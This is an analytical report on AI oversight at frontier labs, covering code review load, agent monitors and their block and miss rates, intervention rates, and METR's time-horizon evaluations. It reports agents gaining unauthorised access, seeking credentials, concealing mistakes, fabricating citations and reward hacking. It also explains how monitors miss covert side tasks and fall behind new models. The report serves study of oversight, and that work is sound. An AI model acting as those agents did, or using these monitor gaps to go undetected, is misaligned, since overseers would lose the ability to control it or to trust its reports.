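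Whether the extra lines needed extra comments depends on what they contained. AI tools can produce wordy code, and Bodkin and colleagues also counted files that a program had generated or that developers had copied from other projects. Such files don't need line-by-line comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company, where the number of lines per pull request grew but the number of files did not, and suggests that more verbose AI-generated code may be the reason. But if the added lines contain real logic, reviewers now give each piece of logic less attention, and the drop of a quarter understates the loss.

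Automated review would lower the comment rate too. If a review bot points out a missing test and the author adds it, the human reviewer has one less thing to mention. The open-source figures exclude bot comments, so they would show a decline even if every fault were still caught. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots wrote about half of all comments.

The code may also have improved, leaving reviewers less to criticise. That would not easily explain why comments fell similarly on work without detected AI use, unless AI in fact wrote much of that work. It may well have, since regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, compared with 3.0 times for those with detected use.

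These explanations can be tested. If verbose code explains the decline in comments per line, the decline should shrink when generated files are excluded. If bots explain it, it should be steeper in projects that use them. If better code explains it, there should be fewer escaped defects per thousand lines. Until someone runs these checks, comments per line is useful for choosing which projects to inspect, but too ambiguous to trigger a pause. Even comments per pull request is a rough average, since only 20–26% of pull requests from ordinary accounts received any comment on a specific line of code.

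### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double its engineers' productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

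Because the number of active developers also grew, total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. If a careful review took as long as before and reviewers had no more time for it, the company's load ratio roughly doubled.

Human review coverage fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated reviews with a written comment, which they call substantive, from silent approvals. Substantive review fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The volume figures make it possible to turn these shares into approximate counts:

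| | Before the rise in volume | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |

Human reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, mainly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. In the terms used earlier, oversight achieved rose, but demand for oversight rose much faster, unless automated review reduced the need for human checks.

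The company differs from the established open-source projects, where coverage held. It had chosen to send many changes through AI review and automatic approval, whereas a volunteer project may still require a second person's approval. Coverage also varies among open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the author. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The AI organisations that Bodkin and colleagues selected are prominent and probably have more reviewers than the average project.

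### What flat revert rates can show

Reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests at the company. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble, so reverts should have become more common if weaker review had let many more faults through. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, but it is a weak measure of quality because lenient reviewers would keep it high.

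He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored work soon after merging it. In the week after such a merge, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that people who use AI are simply busier. After adjustment, the difference between these two increases was close to zero.

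Review may have remained adequate. At least 84% of pull requests still had a human or automated review, compared with at least 89% before. Many of the changes that people stopped reading may never have needed a human reader. Human review may also have been catching few bugs in the first place. A 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford is titled *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. But an earlier study of three large software projects, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release.

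Reverts are also a weak test. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change rather than write a fix. Each step is less likely when fewer people have read the code. A security hole or muddled design may also cause no trouble for months.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes a month and 100 of them contain a defect. Reviewers catch 40, and one in ten of the remaining 60 breaks something badly enough to force a revert. That makes six reverts, or 0.6% of changes. If reviewers catch only half as many, 80 defects get through and eight lead to a revert. The revert rate rises to 0.8%, which a manager could easily mistake for noise, while the number of defects left in the code rises from 54 to 72.

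One of the company's figures gives some cause for concern. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for new AI-written code or for old problems that developers finally had time to address. He et al. could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also warn that AI tools write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to identify and may inflate the count. They conclude that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out hidden problems.

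The flat revert rate is decent evidence that the change in review did not cause a disaster within ten months. To show that review was adequate, the company would need the record of escaped defects that Chan and colleagues propose. It could then compare changes that only an AI system had reviewed with similar changes that a person had read.

### What review latency adds

Latency is easier to measure than quality. He et al. split the time a pull request takes into coding, the wait for a first human response, and the period from that response until someone merges or closes it. They compared work by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the wait for a first human response was about 15% longer for AI-authored pull requests and the period after it was about 20% longer.

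The delay has at least two possible causes. Overloaded reviewers may leave pull requests waiting, or they may take more care over code that nobody on the team wrote by hand. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments, which gives some support to the second explanation, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, describes an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

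Company-wide latency could easily mislead a manager into thinking a review bottleneck had cleared. To capture slow cases, He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished. It climbed to 66 hours during 2025, as volume outgrew review capacity, then fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through substantive human review. The share of merged pull requests that received such a review fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. For those pull requests, the time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

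Time to audit has the same weakness if a company averages it only over completed reviews. A change that no qualified reviewer judges drops out of the average, so the average can improve as more changes go unreviewed. The company has to report time to audit alongside coverage and count unreviewed changes as still waiting.

### The volume of code at AI laboratories

None of this evidence comes from inside a leading AI laboratory, where the consequences of poor review may be greatest. The laboratories publish figures on how much code their systems write but far less about how people review it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous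 autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's figure covers code that its engineers have approved.

Anthropic has since reported higher numbers. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, says that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average volume of code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that no outside party has verified the company's internal metrics. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these figures because they promote the coding tool it sells.

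Anthropic's earlier figure was that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. If the newer figure measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Some of that jump may come from a different way of counting. For example, the newer figure could include experimental code, or a few engineers with many agents could pull up the average. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and lines of code are an even poorer guide to the speed of research.

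The volume of code matters for review, whether or not it reflects productivity. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code. At the same pace, reading eight times as much would take four hours, and reading 45 times as much would take 22.5 hours. The half-hour is an assumption, and much of the new code may be trivial, but at 45 times the volume, people cannot be reading all of it the way they did in 2024.

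Anthropic acknowledges that human code review is "a new bottleneck". A later study by the company supports this indirectly. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the study found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and that the work of setting up, directing and supervising them grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The waiting agents resemble Cummings and Mitchell's idle drones, though some may be waiting only because their user is away.

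A bottleneck is not necessarily bad for oversight. As long as code has to wait for a human reviewer, the reviewer's pace limits how much gets merged, and a lack of review capacity delays the company's work. The danger comes from the pressure to relieve the bottleneck. Bodkin and colleagues quote a statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. The company ran this reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This supports automated review, because strong engineers had written the code and the existing checks had missed those bugs. Many staff also believe that Claude's code is now about as good as human code at the company, though not all agree.

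But the test covered only bugs that had already escaped review, so it measures what Claude would add to the old process, not what would be lost if people stopped reviewing. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may also overlook the same mistakes. To find out whether Claude could replace human reviewers, Anthropic would need to collect bugs that people caught before merging and see how many Claude would have missed.

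## Anthropic's figures on how its AI agents are monitored

A pull request contains an agent's finished work. To produce it, the agent may run hundreds of commands, copy data, start experiments and message other agents, and a code reviewer sees almost none of this. Companies rely on automated monitors to watch these actions. The fullest company account of such monitoring is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026. It also covers how much of the company's AI research Claude does and how the company divides its computing power.

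*Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists Anthropic's three measures of oversight as coverage, latency and escalation rate. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes coverage as the share of agent activity that the company monitors, latency as the time until review, and escalation rate as how often the monitoring flags an agent's behaviour. Latency is a looser measure than time to audit, because a quick automated check counts as a review.

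### The August figures

In August, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An *online* monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and can block it. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A separate *offline* monitor later reads transcripts, the written records of what agents did. Each week, it flags roughly 100,000 of them for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

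One in 47,000 amounts to about 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If the 30,000 agents made all of the decisions, each averaged about 45 an hour, day and night, and was blocked roughly once every six weeks.

The offline monitor flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At that rate, it must read 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week to produce 100,000 flags. If each escalated case is one transcript, people see one in every 1 million to 2 million transcripts through this channel.

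| Reviewer | What it reviews | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Online monitor | Every action, before it takes effect | 100% of actions |
| Further automated review | About 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | 0.1–0.2% of transcripts |
| People | About 50 escalated cases a week | 0.00005–0.0001% of transcripts |

Coverage is therefore complete or almost nil, depending on who counts as a reviewer.

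The figures don't quite fit together. A billion decisions in a month is about 225 million a week, so 50 to 100 million transcripts would contain only two to five decisions each. That is very few for an agent doing research. The offline monitor may also cover other agents, or a "transcript" may be a fragment of a longer session. The estimate of one in a million or two is probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

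### Supervision outside the escalation channel

People see more than a millionth of what Claude does at Anthropic, because the figure of 50 cases a week leaves out the people who assign and review its work. Someone gives each agent its task, either directly or through another agent, and often looks at the result. Even when Claude "leads" a piece of research, a human's role is mainly to review and approve the work, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Engineers also still review enough code for Anthropic to call this a bottleneck.

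But a person who reviews the result may never learn how the agent got there. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI developers. One weakness they identify is that reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent submits with its code of what it did and why. If an agent finishes a job well but uses a password it had no permission to use, its user may be satisfied with the result, and an escalated transcript may be the only way anyone finds out.

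The human part of the escalation channel is small. If a careful reading takes half an hour, 50 cases need 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts for five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours a week, or some 210 full-time reviewers, which would be expensive but possible for a large company. Reading 50 million transcripts at the same pace would take more than 100,000 people. Anthropic therefore can't realistically avoid automated filtering, but it can choose how strict the filter is.

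If the company sends people the 50 most serious cases each week, the escalation rate depends on how many cases people have time to read. When the number of transcripts doubles, the rate halves, even if the agents behave exactly as before. The lower rate would reflect people examining a smaller share of the agents' work. Help Net Security reported in June that people at Anthropic reviewed roughly 30 summaries a week. If those summaries are the same kind of item as the August cases, human review grew by about two-thirds, but whether it kept up with the agents' work depends on how much that work grew in the meantime.

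It would help to know how serious the 51st case, the first below the cut-off, usually is. Reading 50 is enough if that case is trivial, but if it is as worrying as the 50th, people are leaving serious cases unread.

### What the coverage figure includes

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and one of its most capable reasoning models reviews it about 30 minutes later. At 50 million transcripts a week, the remaining 0.1% would be 50,000. If these were randomly selected, the gap would hardly matter, because an agent that often misbehaved would soon do so in a monitored session. But misbehaviour could go undetected indefinitely if they all came from one team or one kind of agent.

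A monitoring coverage figure of 100% includes only the activity that a company has thought to count. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own risk reporting, describes a filter against biological misuse that did not run on one data pipeline from May 2025 to April 2026. The pipeline collected feedback from about 50,000 contractors and held 133 million conversations. Someone had switched off blocking with a setting meant for internal tests, which also turned off the logs that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the stored conversations, and staff who read 62 of the flagged ones found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. The filter was meant to catch misuse by people, not by agents, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way. The company's previous risk report had not covered the pipeline, so a coverage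 figure with the same scope could have stayed at 100% throughout.

August may also have been an unusual month, because Anthropic spent it changing its security practices after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In June, Help Net Security still described the monitoring of coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI as offline, with some warnings arriving only after the code had been merged. The online monitor may therefore have been quite new when Anthropic reported on it. One month's figures cannot show a trend, and Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there are no standard methods for such measurements.

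Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and it will publish its risk assessments. The team could look for agents missing from the count, which nobody can do from a published percentage.

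### Whether automated monitoring counts as human oversight

Supporters of automated monitoring can point out that nothing else would work at this scale. If people spent ten seconds approving each of a billion decisions a month, it would take 2.8 million hours, the work of about 17,000 full-time staff. Those staff would probably soon approve almost everything without thinking. The online monitor also acts before any harm occurs, whereas a person who reads the transcript the next day can only discover the harm afterwards.

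Automated filters are also better than random human checks at finding rare events. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At that rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts, reviewers who read 50 random transcripts a week would find one about every 46,000 years. Even a mediocre filter that showed reviewers one of the four would use their time far better.

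Monitoring also depends on accurate logs, and so far it seems to have them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 the agent both overstepped its task and practised some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. This is encouraging, although cases in which an agent did erase the evidence would be less likely to make the list.

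Sceptics can reply that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as requiring understanding as well as control. The people who read the 50 cases see only transcripts the monitor flagged, so they cannot tell whether it is right about the millions it classed as harmless. The monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent, as Claude may when it reviews its own code. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

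A monitor can also fall behind the agents it watches. Help Net Security explains that when a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with what was normal for the old one until someone updates the rules. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to carry out a second task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions to detect it. How often the monitor caught the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. The study of nine monitors discussed earlier gives reason not to assume that a generally more capable monitor will fix the problem. Coverage stays at 100% when a new model arrives, even if the monitor has become much less effective.

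Both sides have a point, and much of the disagreement disappears if the monitor is treated as a tool. An automated monitor adds to human oversight if people know roughly what it misses and can act on its warnings. If they don't know what it misses, 100% coverage shows only that the monitor is running. Smoke alarms similarly let people supervise a building without a guard in every room, provided someone has tested the alarms with smoke and people respond when they go off.

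### Why the block rate says little about misses

A monitor's *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The August figures reported by Mint do not include one, and it cannot be worked out from the block rate. Here are two imaginary monitors, each of which examines a billion decisions in a month:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 20,000 | 100,000 |
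| Harmful actions blocked | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked by mistake | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Block rate | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1,000 | 81,000 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 81% |

Both companies would publish the same block rate. Anthropic thinks individual agents rarely misbehave, according to Infobae, and it may well be right. Staff would probably notice 81,000 harmful actions a month by other means, but they might miss a few hundred subtle ones. Those would not visibly change the block rate even if the monitor caught them all.

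Changes in the block rate are just as hard to interpret. The rate could fall because agents behave better, because engineers loosened the rules to avoid false alarms, or because agents have learned which actions the monitor stops. A stricter monitor would raise it even as behaviour improved.

Some misconduct also involves no action that a monitor would obviously block. In the week of Anthropic's post, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, according to Scripps News. In some, models sought credentials they were not authorised to have or uploaded files to the public internet, which an online monitor could stop. In others, models concealed mistakes or fabricated a citation, which someone can discover only by checking the work itself.

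OpenAI has published one check of its offline monitor, in which the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It recommends that companies test their monitoring with synthetic attack transcripts (made-up records of an agent misbehaving) and report what share the monitoring sends to human reviewers and what share of those the reviewers escalate.

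Measuring the whole route from monitor to human reviewer matters because an attack can be missed at any stage. At Anthropic, only about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. Suppose the offline monitor flags 90% of attacks, the automated review passes on 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive. People would catch about 49% of attacks (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9), although a test of the first monitor alone would give 90%.

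The choice of metric would matter if companies tied their development plans to it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that laboratories agree on limits on their models' capabilities and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If the milestone were automated coverage of all actions on a company's main platform, Anthropic would have reached it in August. A maximum miss rate would be a more demanding milestone, and the company would have to test the monitor to show that its miss rate was low enough.

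### Intervention rates

Another way to measure oversight is to count how often people step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that among the company's staff, the average number of human interventions per session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

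The obvious explanation is that Claude needed less help. Figures for Claude Code users in general also suggest that people keep paying attention when they approve fewer actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching for problems. Anthropic therefore argues against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. In its view, what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

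The argument is sensible, but it also means that the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose that 100 sessions in August contained 600 moments when someone should have stepped in, and that people did so 540 times, or 90%. In 100 sessions in December, they stepped in 330 times, an average of 3.3 per session. If the better model left only 350 such moments, people caught 94% of them and oversight improved, but if there were still 600, they caught 55% and oversight got worse.

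The doubled success rate makes the more reassuring explanation more likely. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so it could have counted some failures as successes, and the users may have missed those failures too.

Many interruptions are not corrections. When Claude sorted why users interrupt it, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Users would interrupt a faster model less often even if oversight stayed the same.

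Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. These questions can replace interventions, and a well-timed one is arguably better because it comes before the mistake. But the agent then decides when a person gets involved, so its judgement of its own uncertainty needs testing, as a monitor's miss rate does. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

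OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a related figure, the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks presumably includes tasks that failed outright as well as those that succeeded with help, so it is not an intervention rate.

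The average also depends on which tasks people hand over. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run its models. A team that split its work evenly between the two would see agents complete 52% of tasks alone. If it moved to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the figure would rise to 68%, and people would probably step in less often, even though neither the agents nor their supervisors had changed.

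Growing use of agents can also lower the intervention rate. The median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices in October, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000, up 105%. Those heavy users' working hours did not double in a month, so unless they had attention to spare, they would have had to step in less often per hour of agent work, regardless of how much help the agents still needed.

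## Evaluation lag and the limits of METR's task suite

Monitoring records describe what agents have already done. Before giving a new model more freedom, a developer also wants to know what the model can do, so it relies on evaluations, which are sets of tasks given to the model under controlled conditions. Evaluations can fall behind if results arrive after people have started using the model for important work, or if the model is too capable for the test to measure.

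Evaluation lag lasts until there is an adequate evaluation, so it includes both the wait for a late result and the period when the only available test is exhausted. In the second case, faster testing will not help until someone builds a harder test. METR's time horizon, which Timothy B. Lee calls the most famous chart in AI, had both problems in 2026.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean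 of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. Each AI model attempts every task six times.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one behind Elo ratings. It can be written as

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^steepness)

For a task as long as the 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%. With a steepness of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

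The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model also does not succeed half the time on every task as long as its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

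### Too few long tasks

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure is probably higher than 12 because of a mistake in the statistical model, which METR (2026) corrected in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

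METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and added it to its time-horizon chart on 8 May, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Six attempts at each make 30 runs, but a model often passes or fails the same task every time, so the runs provide closer to five independent pieces of evidence than 30. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR now warns that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

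In June, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated by reward hacking counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The lowest figure would make Sol slightly less capable than Opus 4.6, while the highest is almost seven 40-hour weeks. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for judging whether the agent did the job, but it may hide what the model could have done without cheating.

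The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow. At one doubling every four months, that error equals almost five months of growth. The data are therefore much better evidence that horizons are growing quickly than that a particular model has passed a particular value, which is what a threshold requires.

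The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

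Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR accepts part of this criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with internal data from Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, AI systems handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's figure for Mythos Preview at the same success rate is four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster, which would reduce four hours to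 24 minutes. But Naam puts the gap for the newest models at 33 to 41 times, too large for that explanation alone. A company that used METR's horizon to decide how long its agents may work unchecked could let them run for far too long.

### What METR has published since

METR added no new models to its time-horizon page between 8 May and mid-August, when it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. It attributes such gaps to limited capacity and warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Others filled the gap by extrapolating. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate assumes that the link between the index and the time horizon still holds at task lengths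 where nobody has tested it.

METR published separate assessments, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a report in November on the pace of research at Anthropic. Its new measurements of public models came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

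The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

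Tasks that experts must score leave models plenty of room to improve, so they should stay useful for longer, but they also take longer to score. If an expert needs two hours to judge each answer and a model attempts 50 tasks six times each, the judging would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. Tests that a computer can score give fast results, but they cover the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest, partly because developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Keeping the suite useful for longer may therefore delay its results.

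### How long a test lasts

If horizons double every four months, a suite that measures up to 16 hours will last eight months after the best model reaches four hours, because going from four hours to 16 takes two doublings. With the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) found over the whole period since 2019, it would last 14 months.

The estimate is close to what happened. Lee puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about three hours. If that figure doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours nearly ten months later, in June 2026. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours in METR's test in March.

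A tenfold extension of the suite, to 160 hours, would last just over 13 months at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 version of the suite, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, which would shorten that to 12 months. It also forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. If growth returned to the earlier rate of about threefold a year, the extension would last a little over two years.

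Human testing costs more as tasks get longer. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Twenty such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $480,000. AI companies could easily afford that, but it would be harder to find experienced programmers who can set aside four weeks for a test. Lee expects that many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

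On 5 March, METR's Ajeya Cotra described its task suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), meaning that the best models were close to the highest level it could measure. METR's update with longer tasks appeared eight and a half months later, enough time for horizons to double twice.

Top scores on other benchmarks have also quickly approached the maximum. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without training. The lower score comes from a standard setup used for every developer, and the higher one from a setup with memory-management features that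 OpenAI designed.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.9%, 2020 | 88.7%, 2024 | About four years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | Under six months |

MMLU's practical ceiling is about 93%, because some 6.5% of its questions contain errors. The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, since Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Three benchmarks are also too few to prove that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU that appeared in early 2025, was still only 44.7% by April 2026. Still, anyone who writes a benchmark score into a rule should expect to replace it within a year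 or two, perhaps before a law that mentions it takes effect.

### Dating the delay

METR's log of updates lets readers compare the dates of its results with model release dates. Lee says GPT-5.2 came out about two months before Opus 4.6. OpenAI's system card dates GPT-5.3-Codex to 5 February. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day METR published its assessment.

| Model | Public release | METR result or assessment | Delay after release |
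|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | About two months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | None |

On this evidence, METR can keep up with releases, at least when the developer gives it access beforehand. But the times in the table are measured from release, not from first internal use. METR's log and list of assessments do not show when a developer's staff began to rely on a model, and nobody outside the company can calculate the evaluation lag without that date.

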